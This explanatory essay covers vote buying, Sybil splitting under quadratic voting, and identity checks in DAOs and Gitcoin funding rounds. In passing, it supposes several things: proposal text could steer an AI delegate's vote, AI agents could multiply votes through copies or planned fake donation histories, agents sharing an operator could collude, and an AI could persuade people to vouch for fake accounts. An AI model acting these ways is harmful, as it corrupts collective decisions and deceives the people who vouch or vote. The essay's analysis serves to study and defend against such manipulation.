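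In April 2025 someone paid 5 ether to use 19.3 million votes in an election to Arbitrum's oversight and transparency committee, more votes than some of Arbitrum's established delegates had. CryptoSlate puts the price at about $10,000 and the value of the tokens behind the votes at over $6.5 million, so the buyer paid roughly 0.15% of what the tokens were worth. At the exchange rate given in the same article, 5 ether was only about $7,400, or 0.11%.

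The buyer supported Joseph Schiarizzi, who said he hadn't asked for the votes and called vote buying "underpriced and risky." The committee seat would pay up to about 66 ether over a year, including bonuses. A candidate who cared only about the money could justify spending 5 ether if it raised their chance of winning by more than about 8 percentage points.

Elections are a good target for a rented block of votes. In a yes-or-no vote, the block changes the result only if it is larger than the margin, and most DAO proposals pass with more than 80% support. The margin between candidates for the last seat on a committee can be much smaller. Colebrander and Nave give an example with eight candidates for five seats, in which a 10% block lifts the sixth candidate from almost no votes to fourth place.

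Later in 2025, the security company blockful tested this in an election with more at stake, for Arbitrum's Security Council. The council has 12 members, who can veto the DAO's proposals and make emergency repairs if nine agree, so four hostile members could block a repair. In a forum post, *Governance Security*, blockful announced that it had bought LobbyFi's votes for its own candidacy and would resign by default if it won. A commenter gave the price as 1.4 ether. Delegates with votes left then pushed blockful out of the top six, and it lost.

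Some delegates welcomed the test. Others objected that it had turned a theoretical risk into a real one during a live election, and that even a prompt resignation would disrupt the council. The test showed that delegates can defeat a purchase if they know about it and haven't yet cast all their votes. A more secretive buyer could wait until most delegates had voted, since votes in that election are final. According to blockful, a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million ARB, then worth about $8.5 million.

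Taking over the whole DAO would be much harder. Colebrander and Nave estimate that an attacker would need about 200 million ARB to reliably pass a malicious proposal. In early 2025, vote markets and lenders together could supply only about 75 million.

### Why a rented vote costs so little

Someone who sells their vote gives up the chance that it would have prevented a bad result. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, in *B-Privacy*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, model this decision. If the buyer can see how everyone voted, a holder who cares only about their own gains and losses will sell when

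payment ≥ chance of deciding the vote × loss from a bad outcome.

Suppose a proposal would destroy 20% of a token's value. The table compares a small holder with a whale, using made-up chances of deciding the vote.

| | Small holder | Whale |
|---|---|---|
| Value of tokens | $500 | $5 million |
| Loss if the proposal passes | $100 | $1 million |
| Chance of deciding the vote | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
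| Lowest price for the votes | 1 cent | $200,000 |

Together, ten thousand of these small holders own as many tokens as the whale and would also lose $1 million. But each of them is right that their own vote hardly matters, so a buyer could get all their votes for a cent each, or $100 in total.

Delegates who own few tokens might also be cheap to bribe, because they lose little from a bad result. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that many delegates are publicly known, so those who take a bribe could lose their reputation and future income or face criminal charges. An AI delegate has no career to protect, though its operator may, and an attacker who can use the text of a proposal to steer its vote doesn't need to bribe anyone.

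The formula gives the lowest price a seller would accept, but many holders don't bother to sell. LobbyFi had only 122 sellers, and one of them supplied over 92% of its votes. Its fixed-price sales in the first quarter of 2025 brought in 5.2 ether, compared with the 81 it would have earned by selling its block on every proposal. Sellers earned about 0.8% a year, which gives most people little reason to learn how the market works. An AI agent that manages someone's tokens could offer the votes for sale automatically. If many agents did this, far more votes would be available to rent, and competition between sellers could push the price down further.

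Votes cost more when each one changes the result. Curve, an exchange, regularly creates new tokens to reward people who supply its trading pools, and its members vote on how to divide them. Each pool's share depends on its share of the votes, so every vote moves some money. Projects pay members to vote for their pools, in a market that Breckenridge and colleagues put at over $250 million. Members must lock up their tokens to vote, but they can still sell their votes.

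### The case for vote markets

Most tokens aren't used to vote, so a market can put idle votes to use. It pays their owners, helps proposals reach quorum, lets people who care strongly about a decision spend money to influence it, and makes private deals public. LobbyFi itself makes this argument, and describes Arbitrum's existing system as a "7-party plutocracy." In an auction, opponents of a bad proposal can also bid for the votes.

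Colebrander and Nave give an example where paying for votes may have led to a fairer result. In April 2022 a hacker took $80 million from lending pools run by Tribe DAO. Its members voted to compensate everyone affected, then narrowly reversed the decision. Two other DAOs, Olympus and Frax, had lost about $21 million between them. They offered Tribe's token holders roughly 10 cents per token, or over $9 million in total, to support repayment. In September, Tribe voted to repay all the victims. Olympus and Frax stood to recover more than they offered, but their campaign also helped other victims who hadn't paid for it.

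But the price of a vote doesn't include the harm to everyone else. In the example above, a buyer who stood to gain $1,000 could spend $100 on votes and cost the small holders $1 million. An auction would help if those holders bid against the buyer, but each of them would rather let someone else pay. They have the same reason not to bid as not to vote.

LobbyFi can partly deal with this by refusing to sell votes on proposals it considers harmful and voting against them instead. It also sets the prices, usually at 1% of the expected gain when a proposal has an obvious beneficiary. The DAO's protection therefore depends on the judgment of a company that earns money by selling votes.

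### Secret ballots

Someone who buys votes needs to check how the sellers voted, which is easy when votes are public. In 2021 a proposal at Venus, a lending DAO, offered $29 million in tokens to people who voted for it. It passed, and the developers had to cancel it. Secret ballots make such offers harder to enforce, but DAOs rarely keep votes secret for long. The voting platform Snapshot can encrypt votes while voting is open, but it reveals how each address voted afterwards, so a buyer can still check before paying.

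Even permanent secrecy may not hide how people voted when their votes have different weights, because the totals can reveal it. Suppose three people have 50.3, 20.1 and 4.6 votes, and the DAO publishes only the result, 54.9 for and 20.1 against. Only 50.3 and 4.6 add up to 54.9, so the people with those votes must have voted for, and the person with 20.1 against.

When no voter is large enough to identify this way, a computer can look for combinations of voters whose token balances add up to the published totals. These balances often run to 18 decimal places, so usually only one combination fits. The search is practical for up to about 45 voters.

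Breckenridge and colleagues tried both methods on 3,844 Snapshot proposals from 31 DAOs. They treated the votes as secret, then checked their answers against the public record. They could identify at least one person's vote with certainty in 81% of the proposals, and everyone's in 29%. Where the methods worked, they revealed the votes of an average of 42% of the voters, who had 85% of the voting weight.

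Breckenridge and colleagues solve this by adding a random number to the totals before they are published. The DAO announces the true winner separately, so the random number can't change the result. The number comes from a Laplace distribution, in which small values are common and large ones are rare. They set the distribution's spread so that, 95% of the time, the error is no more than 10% of all votes cast. For example, if 60 million out of 100 million votes were in favor, the published figure would usually be between 50 and 70 million.

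Noise makes bribery more expensive because the buyer can't reliably tell who kept their side of the deal. A holder now sells when

payment ≥ (chance of deciding the vote × loss from a bad outcome) ÷ extra chance of getting paid for voting as agreed.

When votes are public, the extra chance of payment is 1, which gives the earlier formula. If the DAO publishes only the winner, the buyer can base payment only on whether the proposal passed. Voting as agreed then improves a holder's chance of payment only if their vote decides the result. The extra chance of payment therefore equals the chance of casting the deciding vote, and the two cancel out, so the payment must cover the holder's entire loss. In the earlier example, the small holder's price rises from 1 cent to $100, and the whale's from $200,000 to $1 million. If the DAO publishes totals with noise added, prices fall in between.

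Breckenridge and colleagues estimated the cheapest way to get a 90% chance of winning each of 2,503 proposals in 27 DAOs. Publishing vote totals with added noise, instead of every individual vote, raised the cost 3.5-fold on average. The paper's introduction describes this comparison differently, as one between noisy and exact totals.

The benefit varied widely between DAOs. In 23 of the 27, fewer than five voters, on average, could have reversed a result by switching sides, and noise was much less effective at hiding such large voters. Costs rose far more in the other four, where reversing a result took more than ten voters. Breckenridge and colleagues warn that noise could give a false sense of security in a DAO dominated by whales.

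In their simulations, whales are also the best people to bribe. The cheapest plan for one proposal with 556 voters paid only 16 of them, even when all votes were public. This seems to conflict with the idea that small holders sell for almost nothing, but the simulations draw everyone's potential loss from the same range, regardless of how many tokens they own. That assumption may be reasonable for delegates who vote with other people's tokens, but owners with more tokens have more to lose.

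Breckenridge and colleagues list other simplifications. The model covers only yes-or-no votes in which everyone takes part, and it assumes that voters know how likely others are to hold each view. The method for finding the cheapest bribes is approximate, so the true minimum cost could be lower.

The most important assumption in defending against vote markets is that sellers can't prove how they voted. LobbyFi's sellers don't need to, because they delegate their votes to LobbyFi, which casts them. Secret ballots would therefore do little to stop this kind of renting if holders could still prove the delegation.

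Buyers can use secrecy too. Researchers have built prototypes of "dark DAOs," programs that buy votes without revealing the sale. Colebrander and Nave found no sign of one in Arbitrum as of early 2025. Arbitrum's delegates kept blockful off the Security Council because it had told them about its purchase. They would have had no such warning about votes bought through a dark DAO.

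## Quadratic voting, and how splitting accounts defeats it

When votes are proportional to tokens, someone who doubles their holding doubles their votes. Under a concave rule, each additional token adds fewer votes than the last, which reduces the advantage of large holders. The best-known concave rule is quadratic voting, where votes grow with the square root of the tokens or credits committed. Someone who commits 100 times as many tokens as another member gets only 10 times as many votes.

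### Why the price is a square

Quadratic voting began as a way to sell votes for money. Lalley and Weyl (2014) analyze a group choosing between two options in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*. Members buy votes for the option they prefer, and the price is the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100.

A member keeps buying as long as the next vote is worth more than it costs. For someone who already has v votes, one more costs about 2v, so they stop when

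2v = p × u,

where p is the chance that one more vote changes the result and u is how much the result is worth to them. If p is the same for everyone, someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes, and the side with more at stake in total wins. Other prices don't do this. If v votes cost v³, someone who cares four times as much buys only twice as many. With one free vote each, a majority that barely cares can beat a minority that cares a great deal.

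*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) summarizes the theory: if voters agree on the chance that an extra vote matters, a price for votes leads to the best decision if and only if it is quadratic. Lalley and Weyl show that voters don't agree on this chance when everyone buys votes in their own interest. They still find the rule "asymptotically efficient," meaning the loss from wrong decisions shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

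"Best" here depends on what people will pay, so rich members count for more. Polls can avoid this by giving every voter the same number of credits to spread over several questions.

DAO versions usually count tokens without taking them. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes this as equivalent to buying votes, but letting members keep their tokens removes the reason for the quadratic rule. They have no reason to hold back on proposals they hardly care about, so their votes reflect their wealth rather than the strength of their views. The rule still discounts large holdings, but this works only if each person has one account. Bennett and colleagues point out that Lalley and Weyl warned against high-stakes uses without identity checks.

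### Splitting a holding

Someone with w tokens in one account has √w votes. If they divide the tokens evenly over n accounts, each account has √(w/n) votes, and the total is

n × √(w/n) = √(nw).

In Sybil splitting, one owner divides a holding among many accounts to be counted as many voters. Under quadratic voting, an even split among four accounts doubles the owner's votes, and an even split among a hundred multiplies them by ten. Splitting evenly yields the most votes because evening out the balances of two unequal accounts increases their combined votes.

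Fees are the only limit. Suppose each account costs c tokens to fund and vote from, and holds x tokens when the vote takes place. Each account then uses up x + c tokens, so the owner can afford w/(x + c) of them, and their total is

w × √x / (x + c).

If x is tiny, nearly all the tokens go on fees, while a large x yields few votes per token because of the square root. The owner gets the most votes when x = c, spending half their tokens on fees and keeping half in the accounts. Substituting c for x gives 1/(2√c) votes per token. This rate doesn't depend on w, so votes are again proportional to wealth.

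With a fee of 0.01 tokens, each account holds 0.01 tokens and casts 0.1 votes, which works out at 5 votes per token:

| Tokens owned | Votes from one account | Accounts in the best split | Votes after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 million | 5 million |

Members who don't split their tokens across accounts still have their votes discounted, so they are worse off than under one token, one vote. A hundred members with 10,000 tokens each, all in single accounts, have 10,000 votes together. One more member with the same holding could split it across many accounts and outvote them all five to one. If everyone split, votes would again be proportional to tokens, but everyone would have spent half their tokens on fees.

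A program can routinely run 500,000 accounts. An owner might even split their tokens across accounts without meaning to cheat. If they run 100 AI agents and give each its own account with an equal share of the tokens, they get ten times the votes they would get from a single account.

### What an attack would cost

Bennett and colleagues prove that this problem affects every rule that bases votes only on each account's balance, not just the square root. If a balance of m tokens gets any votes, someone can fill as many accounts with m tokens as their holding allows, and their votes then grow at least in proportion to that holding. Fees reduce the number of accounts they can fill, but their votes still grow at least proportionally. For a concave rule f and a fee of c tokens per account, the upper limit on votes per token is the highest value of f(x)/(x + c), where x is the balance in each account.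 A large enough holder can get as close to that limit as they like.

Bennett and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack using the ten most recently completed proposals, as of April 2026, in each of five DAOs. The fifth, ZKsync, runs a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, as Arbitrum does. The researchers recalculated everyone's votes under four rules, then worked out how much an attacker would need in tokens and fees to match all the votes cast. The table gives the average for each DAO.

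| DAO | One token, one vote | Square root | Logarithm | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | $3,300 | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | $2,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | $1,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | $4,300 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | $4,900 | $1,300 |

Quadratic voting would make an attack on Uniswap about 4,000 times cheaper. Rules that discount large holdings even more heavily are cheaper still to attack, because an account gets most of its votes from its first few tokens.

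Without splitting the same $74,900 across accounts, an attacker would have only 1/259 of the votes needed on Uniswap. By the formula above, that ratio implies that the attacker would use roughly 134,000 accounts and pay about 28 cents in fees for each.

The estimates assume that other members vote as they did before. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a visible attack might bring out more voters and raise the cost, but they think the gap is too wide for this to matter much. Even if Uniswap's defenders cast ten times as many votes, an attacker would need about $749,000, a small fraction of $302.6 million.

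The study also makes attacks look cheaper by applying each rule to the addresses that voted, many of which belong to delegates. Suppose a delegate represents 400 holders with 10,000 tokens each. The study would count the delegate's 4 million tokens as 2,000 votes, their square root. A DAO that took the square root of each holder's tokens before adding them up would count 40,000 votes, and an attacker would need 20 times as much money to match them. Even with that adjustment, quadratic voting would be far cheaper to attack than one token, one vote.

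### Fees and minimum balances

A DAO could try to stop splitting by raising the fee for each account. In the example with 10,000 tokens, doubling the fee from 0.01 to 0.02 cuts the votes per token from 5 to about 3.5. The DAO would have to quadruple the fee to halve the votes per token. With either increase, twice the wealth still buys twice the votes.

A high enough fee per account would stop a particular holder from splitting. Someone with 10,000 tokens gains nothing from a second account if each account costs more than a third of their holding, or about 3,333 tokens. But at that fee, anyone with fewer than 3,333 tokens couldn't afford to vote, and a holder with a million tokens would still gain from splitting.

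Minimum balances have the same drawback. If an account needs at least one token to vote, someone with 10,000 tokens can fill about 9,900 accounts and cast 9,900 votes. A minimum of 100 tokens reduces the total to about 1,000 votes, which is still ten times what the same tokens would get in one account. That minimum would also exclude everyone with fewer than 100 tokens, the people quadratic voting is supposed to help.

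Refundable deposits tie up the attacker's money without taking it. Fees that rise with each additional account could work, but the DAO would have to know which accounts share an owner. Bennett and colleagues therefore recommend combining concave voting with identity checks, or with a second, token-weighted vote that a proposal must also pass.

### Why a better formula won't help

Let f(w) be the number of votes for an account with w tokens, and suppose accounts are free. Splitting never pays if

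f(x + y) ≥ f(x) + f(y)

for any two balances x and y. Merging never pays if the inequality points the other way. A rule that rewards neither must therefore give x + y tokens exactly as many votes as x and y get separately. Two tokens then get twice as many votes as one, half a token gets half as many, and so on for every fraction. Since votes can't be negative, the only possibility is f(w) = w × f(1), which is one token, one vote, up to a change of units.

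The condition on splitting alone rules out favoring small holders, because it implies that someone with 100 times the tokens gets at least 100 times the votes. A rule that squares each balance satisfies this condition but rewards merging. Two accounts with 10 tokens each get 200 votes in total, while one account with 20 tokens gets 400.

A similar result holds for Bitcoin, whose miners use computing power to compete for the right to add the next block of transactions and collect a reward. On average, each miner's income is proportional to their computing power. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019), Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that this is the only way to hand out the whole reward that ignores miners' names and gives them no reason to split their power across several identities or pool it with others.

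Their proof starts with m miners who each have one unit of computing power. A rule that ignores names must give each of them 1/m of the reward. If a single large miner replaces h of them, it must get exactly h/m, because with more, the small miners would have gained by joining together, and with less, the large miner would gain by splitting up. The proof repeats this step until it covers every mix of sizes. Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin*, start from similar conditions and also conclude that any system that meets them must have Bitcoin's reward scheme.

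The mathematics applies to votes if "share of the reward" becomes "share of the votes." The part about splitting also holds in practice, since an owner who casts all their votes the same way has the same effect from one account or a thousand. The part about merging holds less well, because twice the reward is worth twice as much to a miner, but twice the votes may bring much more than twice the power. Two holders with 26% and 25% of the votes gain no votes by combining, but together they control every decision. Unlike miners sharing income, they must first agree on what they want.

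Both papers also find that no rule can satisfy the conditions if miners dislike risk and each reward goes to a single winner. Small miners then pool their power to get a steadier income. Chen and colleagues show that the problem disappears if each miner receives an exact share of every reward. Token holders in a DAO already get their votes with certainty, but risk would matter if the DAO chose its decision-makers by a lottery weighted by tokens.

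### Quadratic voting among known voters

The Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives could use quadratic voting without worrying about fake accounts, since they all knew who the members were. In spring 2019, according to The Colorado Sun, supporters of many bills were competing for the same $40 million. After weeks of discussion settled nothing, the Democrats ranked the bills with a quadratic vote. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* reports that the vote produced clear priorities and helped leaders better understand what members supported.

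RadicalxChange helped run the vote, so this isn't an independent assessment. A clear ranking also isn't necessarily a better one. But the Democrats found the method useful enough to keep using it for several years.

Secrecy ended Colorado House Democrats' use of quadratic voting. Lawmakers voted anonymously, and KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023) describes published rankings that didn't show how anyone had voted. According to Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*, a Denver court ruled the system illegal in January 2024, and House Democrats replaced it that spring. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* calls transparency a crucial lesson for public bodies. A secret ballot makes a DAO member harder to bribe, but in a legislature it also keeps citizens from holding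 their representatives to account.

Even voters who can't split their credits across accounts can gain a similar advantage by working together. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers a program run by Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, in which approved voters divide money among projects. Suppose two voters have T credits each and support different projects. If each backs only their own favorite, each project gets √T votes. If both split their credits equally between the two projects, each project gets √(T/2) votes from each voter, for a total of √(2T), or about 41% more.

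Ten voters with ten favorites could more than triple their votes this way. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* cites work by Weyl that found quadratic voting somewhat robust to certain kinds of collusion and fraud. Human voters also have to find partners and trust them to keep their word. AI agents might find this easier, especially if the same operator runs them.

### Gitcoin's funding rounds

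Gitcoin, the DAO that funds open-source software, has the longest record with a related method called quadratic funding. People donate to projects, and a subsidy from larger sponsors tops up the donations. The formula adds up the square roots of a project's donations and squares the total to get the amount the project should receive. One donation of $100 gives (√100)² = $100, so there is no subsidy. A hundred donations of $1 give 100² = $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. Gitcoin then scales all the subsidies to fit its budget, usually $50,000 to $200,000 per round.

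The formula rewards projects with many supporters, but it would also pay $9,900 to one person with a hundred accounts. Gitcoin therefore gave more weight to donors who verified accounts with services such as GitHub, and used human reviewers, fixed rules and a machine-learning model to find fake donors. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* gives results for four rounds:

| Round | Estimated fake accounts, as a share of donors | Accounts flagged | Flags per estimated fake account |
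|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 853 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 16.4% | 8,100 | 1.70 |
| 13 | 14.1% | 2,071 | 0.84 |
| 14 | 22.1% | 16,073 | 1.62 |

In round 14, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of its 44,886 donors and ignored their donations when calculating subsidies. It estimated that only about 9,900 donors were fake. If that estimate is right, at least 6,000 of the flagged donors were genuine. Gitcoin partly blames a cut in human reviews, from 12,000 in round 13 to 3,000 in round 14, which left its detection model relying more on fixed rules.

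Many of the fake donors used several accounts to collect more of an airdrop they hoped the projects would later give to donors. They weren't trying to redirect the subsidy, but the extra accounts redirected it anyway.

Gitcoin defended its approach of letting everyone in and looking for fakes afterward. In its report, it imagined a round with 100 accounts, 20 of them fake. If strict checks gave only 20 people a full say and another 20 a partial one, a small group would hold the power that the method was meant to spread widely.

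Checking identities wouldn't have fixed everything, because large groups of real supporters can distort the result too. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe one project that benefits two people and another that benefits only one. If that one person has enough friends who donate for that person's sake, the second project gets nearly all the subsidy. Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds. Six said the formula favored the most popular projects, and several called it a popularity contest.

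Miller and colleagues designed a replacement that gives more money to projects with support from different groups. The original formula adds some subsidy for every pair of donors. The new one does so for every pair of groups, and leaves out donors who belong to both. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it treated everyone who gave to a particular project as a group. If someone splits $100 evenly among a hundred accounts that give to the same project and no other, the accounts all belong to the same group and count like a single donor of $100, so splitting gains nothing.

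This doesn't contradict the proof about balances, because the new formula also uses each account's other donations. The formula is still vulnerable to an attacker who makes each account donate to a different mix of projects, and an AI agent could plan thousands of such donation histories. One round manager also complained that the formula penalizes people who independently reach the same conclusion.

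Of the 38 rounds held after the new formula was introduced in late 2023, 32 used it alone or blended it with the old one. All eight managers thought it distributed money better, though half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. Miller and colleagues also found better results in simulations with 25 donors. They evaluated their own design in both cases, but the managers who adopted it could have kept the old formula.

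By October 2025, Gitcoin's partner Giveth was combining several safeguards in two rounds with $300,000 in subsidies. Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) reports that donors had to pass a check based on Gitcoin's Passport system, and only donations above $1 counted. Giveth also used the new formula and capped each project's subsidy. Some fake accounts still got through, but removing the ones Giveth found made no practical difference to the results. In the larger round, ten projects reached the $10,000 cap, so the cap determined how half of that round's subsidies were distributed.

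The safeguards also hurt at least one project that had followed the rules. A co-founder of Recon, a software tool, complained that it had ranked fifth by donations and 13th by number of donors, but only 28th by subsidy. Giveth replied that only nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, had qualified. Four of the nine came from people who had donated to nothing else, so the formula gave those donations little weight.

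Gitcoin has since decided to end the grants program. MathildaDV's *Q1 2026 Budget Report* (2026) describes the decision as part of a change in strategy. According to the proposal behind it, a general grants program could drift "toward irrelevance." Quadratic funding continues elsewhere. In May 2026 Giveth completed a round for Ethereum security projects with a subsidy pool of 637 ether, a record according to EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026).

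## Identity checks and the problem of copied agents

Quadratic voting needs one account per person, and so does any rule that gives members equal votes. If every AI agent gets one vote, members can get more votes by paying to run copies, so the rule still favors members with money. Each copy has to run only long enough to vote, so running copies could cost far less than buying voting tokens.

### What to count as one voter

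A group could count models, operators or human principals (the people an agent acts for) instead of copies. Suppose Ana runs one agent, Ben runs 1,000 copies of one agent, and a cooperative runs one agent for its 50 members. Ana's and Ben's agents use the same AI model, and the cooperative's uses a different one.

| One vote for each | Ana | Ben | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
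| Model | Shares 1 with Ben | Shares 1 with Ana | 1 |
| Operator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human principal | 1 | 1 | 50 |

If the group gives each model one vote, Ben gains nothing from his copies, but he and Ana have to share a vote even when they disagree. Millions of people could have to share one vote if they use the same popular model. Ben could also retrain the model slightly and register each version as a new one. The group would have to decide how different two models must be to count separately, and Ben would then retrain just enough to qualify.

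Counting operators is unfair to the cooperative, whose 50 members together have no more say than Ana. It also gives Ben a reason to set up shell companies and register each as an operator.

Counting human principals comes closest to "one person, one vote." In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes this for whole countries. Each citizen would have one AI agent that votes on every law according to the citizen's views, and citizens could step in to vote personally. Lavi worries that disinformation could sway many agents at once, and that the people powerful enough to set up such a system would not want to give up their power.

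Ben can still cheat under this rule if he gets hold of other people's credentials. The rule also shuts out people who can't prove who they are, and it never gives an AI agent a vote of its own.

### Could an AI system deserve a vote?

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider software that is conscious and has interests that matter morally. Because such minds would be easy to copy, they could soon outnumber humans. Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including over property rights and public spending on benefits.

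Shulman and Bostrom are wary of reserving votes for humans, since people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. They discuss two principles of non-discrimination, under which two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. An AI system that matched a person in both function and experience would seem to have as good a claim to a vote.

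To find a fair rule for copies, they ask what we would accept if humans could duplicate themselves. We would probably change our constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones." For example, anyone who made copies might have to share their voting power with them. Someone with 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. The same rule could apply to humans and software without discriminating between them.

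Sharing a vote makes sense while the copies want the same things. After years of separate lives they may want different things, and each would still have far less say than someone who had never made a copy. Human parents don't lose part of their vote when a child turns 18. But if copies earned full votes by becoming different, people would have a reason to create copies that differed just enough to qualify.

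*Ideas wanted*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers the same problem for human minds run as software. One commenter argued that a society would have to restrict copying severely to keep one vote per copy, or else leave most copies without a vote. The commenter also questioned whether democracy suits such minds. Humans have broadly similar needs and abilities, which is part of the case for giving them equal rights, but software minds could differ much more.

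Another reply, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse the possibility that a single digital mind could have stronger claims than any human with the possibility that many ordinary digital minds could outweigh humans by their numbers. Sharing votes among copies addresses only the second possibility. If votes should depend on how much a decision affects each voter, a single mind with far more at stake might deserve more than one vote.

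*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes some proposals in a later paper by Bostrom and Shulman as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, because they adapt ideas from human rights to a world where the concepts behind those rights may no longer apply. One of those concepts may be the separate individual who can be counted as one voter.

Developers might also be able to choose what a digital mind wants. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans could protect themselves by creating a large majority of digital minds that support human rights and privileges, though they question whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's consent. Developers could use the same technique to create voters who always agree with them. Before giving an AI system its own vote, a group would therefore need evidence that the system has interests and that its votes express them.

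### Voting without identity checks

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under extra names. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, explain that such rules can achieve little when extra names are free. With two options, the best false-name-proof rule is a unanimity rule, which picks an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise flips a coin.

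Extra votes never help under this rule. If someone has voted against you, one vote from you forces a coin flip, and further votes change nothing. If nobody has, one vote is enough to win. But 100 people who want one option have only a 50% chance of beating one person who wants the other. With three or more options, the best rule is to pick two at random, ignoring the votes, and apply the unanimity rule to those two.

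Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, find a better rule for cases where extra votes cost something. Let c be the cost of an extra vote divided by what winning is worth to the voter. If both options have votes, the leading one wins with probability

1/2 + c × lead,

up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote raises a voter's chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. When c is 0.15, an option that leads by 3 votes to 2 has a 65% chance of winning, and one that leads by 5 to 2 has a 95% chance. Close results become rarer as the number of voters grows, so the majority's choice becomes almost certain to win.

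This works less well when the stakes are high. If an extra identity costs $30 and winning is worth $1 million, c is only 0.00003. An option leading 1,200 votes to 800 would then win 51.2% of the time, and it would need a lead of 16,667 votes to be certain to win.

Voters can also defeat the rule by working together. If c is 0.15 and the votes are tied 2–2, both supporters of one option can cast an extra vote and raise their chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Each pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.30. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that prevents such deals, but it often ignores the majority. If c is 0.1 and each option has the support of at least a third of the voters, the less popular option wins at least 40% of the time in very large groups. These deals require partners to keep their word, which would be easy for agents that share an operator.

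A DAO is unlikely to let a coin flip decide what happens to its treasury, so it needs some way to limit false names, though it may not have to check every voter. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes checking whether selected groups of votes came from different voters and discarding some if they didn't. For example, if a proposal has 1,200 votes for and 800 against, the DAO could confirm that 801 of the votes in favor came from different people. The proposal would then have a majority even if the other votes in favor were fake.

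*Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* assumes that some false names will get through and examines how to judge whether the result was still right. It models each voter as having a random number of identities, independently of other voters. This may fit people who casually open a second account, but not an attacker who buys exactly as many identities as they need.

### How proof of personhood works

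Proof of personhood is a check meant to give each human exactly one credential. When someone enrolls, the system tries to establish that they are human and haven't enrolled before. It then issues a credential, which the voting program accepts once per proposal. Most of the difficulty is in detecting people who enroll twice.

**Biometric systems** compare people's physical traits. World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its device, the Orb, scans people's irises, and those who pass the check receive a World ID.

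Checking for duplicates gets harder as more people join, because the system has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, it would wrongly reject about 1.8% of newcomers. A stricter standard for a match would reject fewer people by mistake, but more people could then enroll twice.

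**Social-graph systems**, such as BrightID, check who is connected to whom. An attacker can easily create 1,000 fake accounts that vouch for each other, but getting real people to vouch for them is harder. Conitzer, Immorlica and colleagues (2010) propose excluding accounts that connect to trusted ones through only a few others. If only three real people vouch for the fake accounts, removing those three disconnects the whole group from the trusted accounts, so the system excludes it. The same test can also exclude a newcomer or a small community with few outside contacts. An AI agent that can hold convincing conversations might also persuade more real people to vouch for it.

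**Credential-based systems** check accounts that a person already has. Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, collects "stamps" from services such as GitHub. This is convenient for people who already use these services, and it doesn't require a body scan. But having an account doesn't prove that its owner has no others, and an attacker can collect whichever stamps are easiest to get.

Conitzer and Yokoo discuss tests that don't require people to identify themselves. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for humans and hard for programs, but one person can solve many, and AI systems have become much better at solving them. Researchers also tried memory tests designed so that a person could pass only once, because memories of the first attempt would cause confusion on the second. The results were too unreliable for practical use.

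Bennett and colleagues describe a trade-off among privacy, inclusion and resistance to farmed credentials (those an attacker collects or buys in bulk). A scan makes it harder for one person to enroll many times, but people must trust the operator with information about their bodies. Stamps reveal less but are easier to farm. Requiring more stamps makes farming harder but excludes more people with few online accounts.

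World shows how hard it is to combine privacy with inclusion. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* lists nine places that had investigated or banned the Orb or Worldcoin, including Brazil, Germany, Hong Kong, India and Kenya. By March 2026, World reported having verified nearly 18 million people, about 0.2% of the world's population. A DAO that accepted only World IDs would exclude everyone else until they enrolled, and some people live in places where they can't enroll.

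### The market in verified identities

People were selling Worldcoin credentials before the project fully launched. In May 2023, The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reported prices as low as $30. About 1.7 million people, most of them in the Global South, had signed up by then. Worldcoin acknowledged the problem and announced countermeasures.

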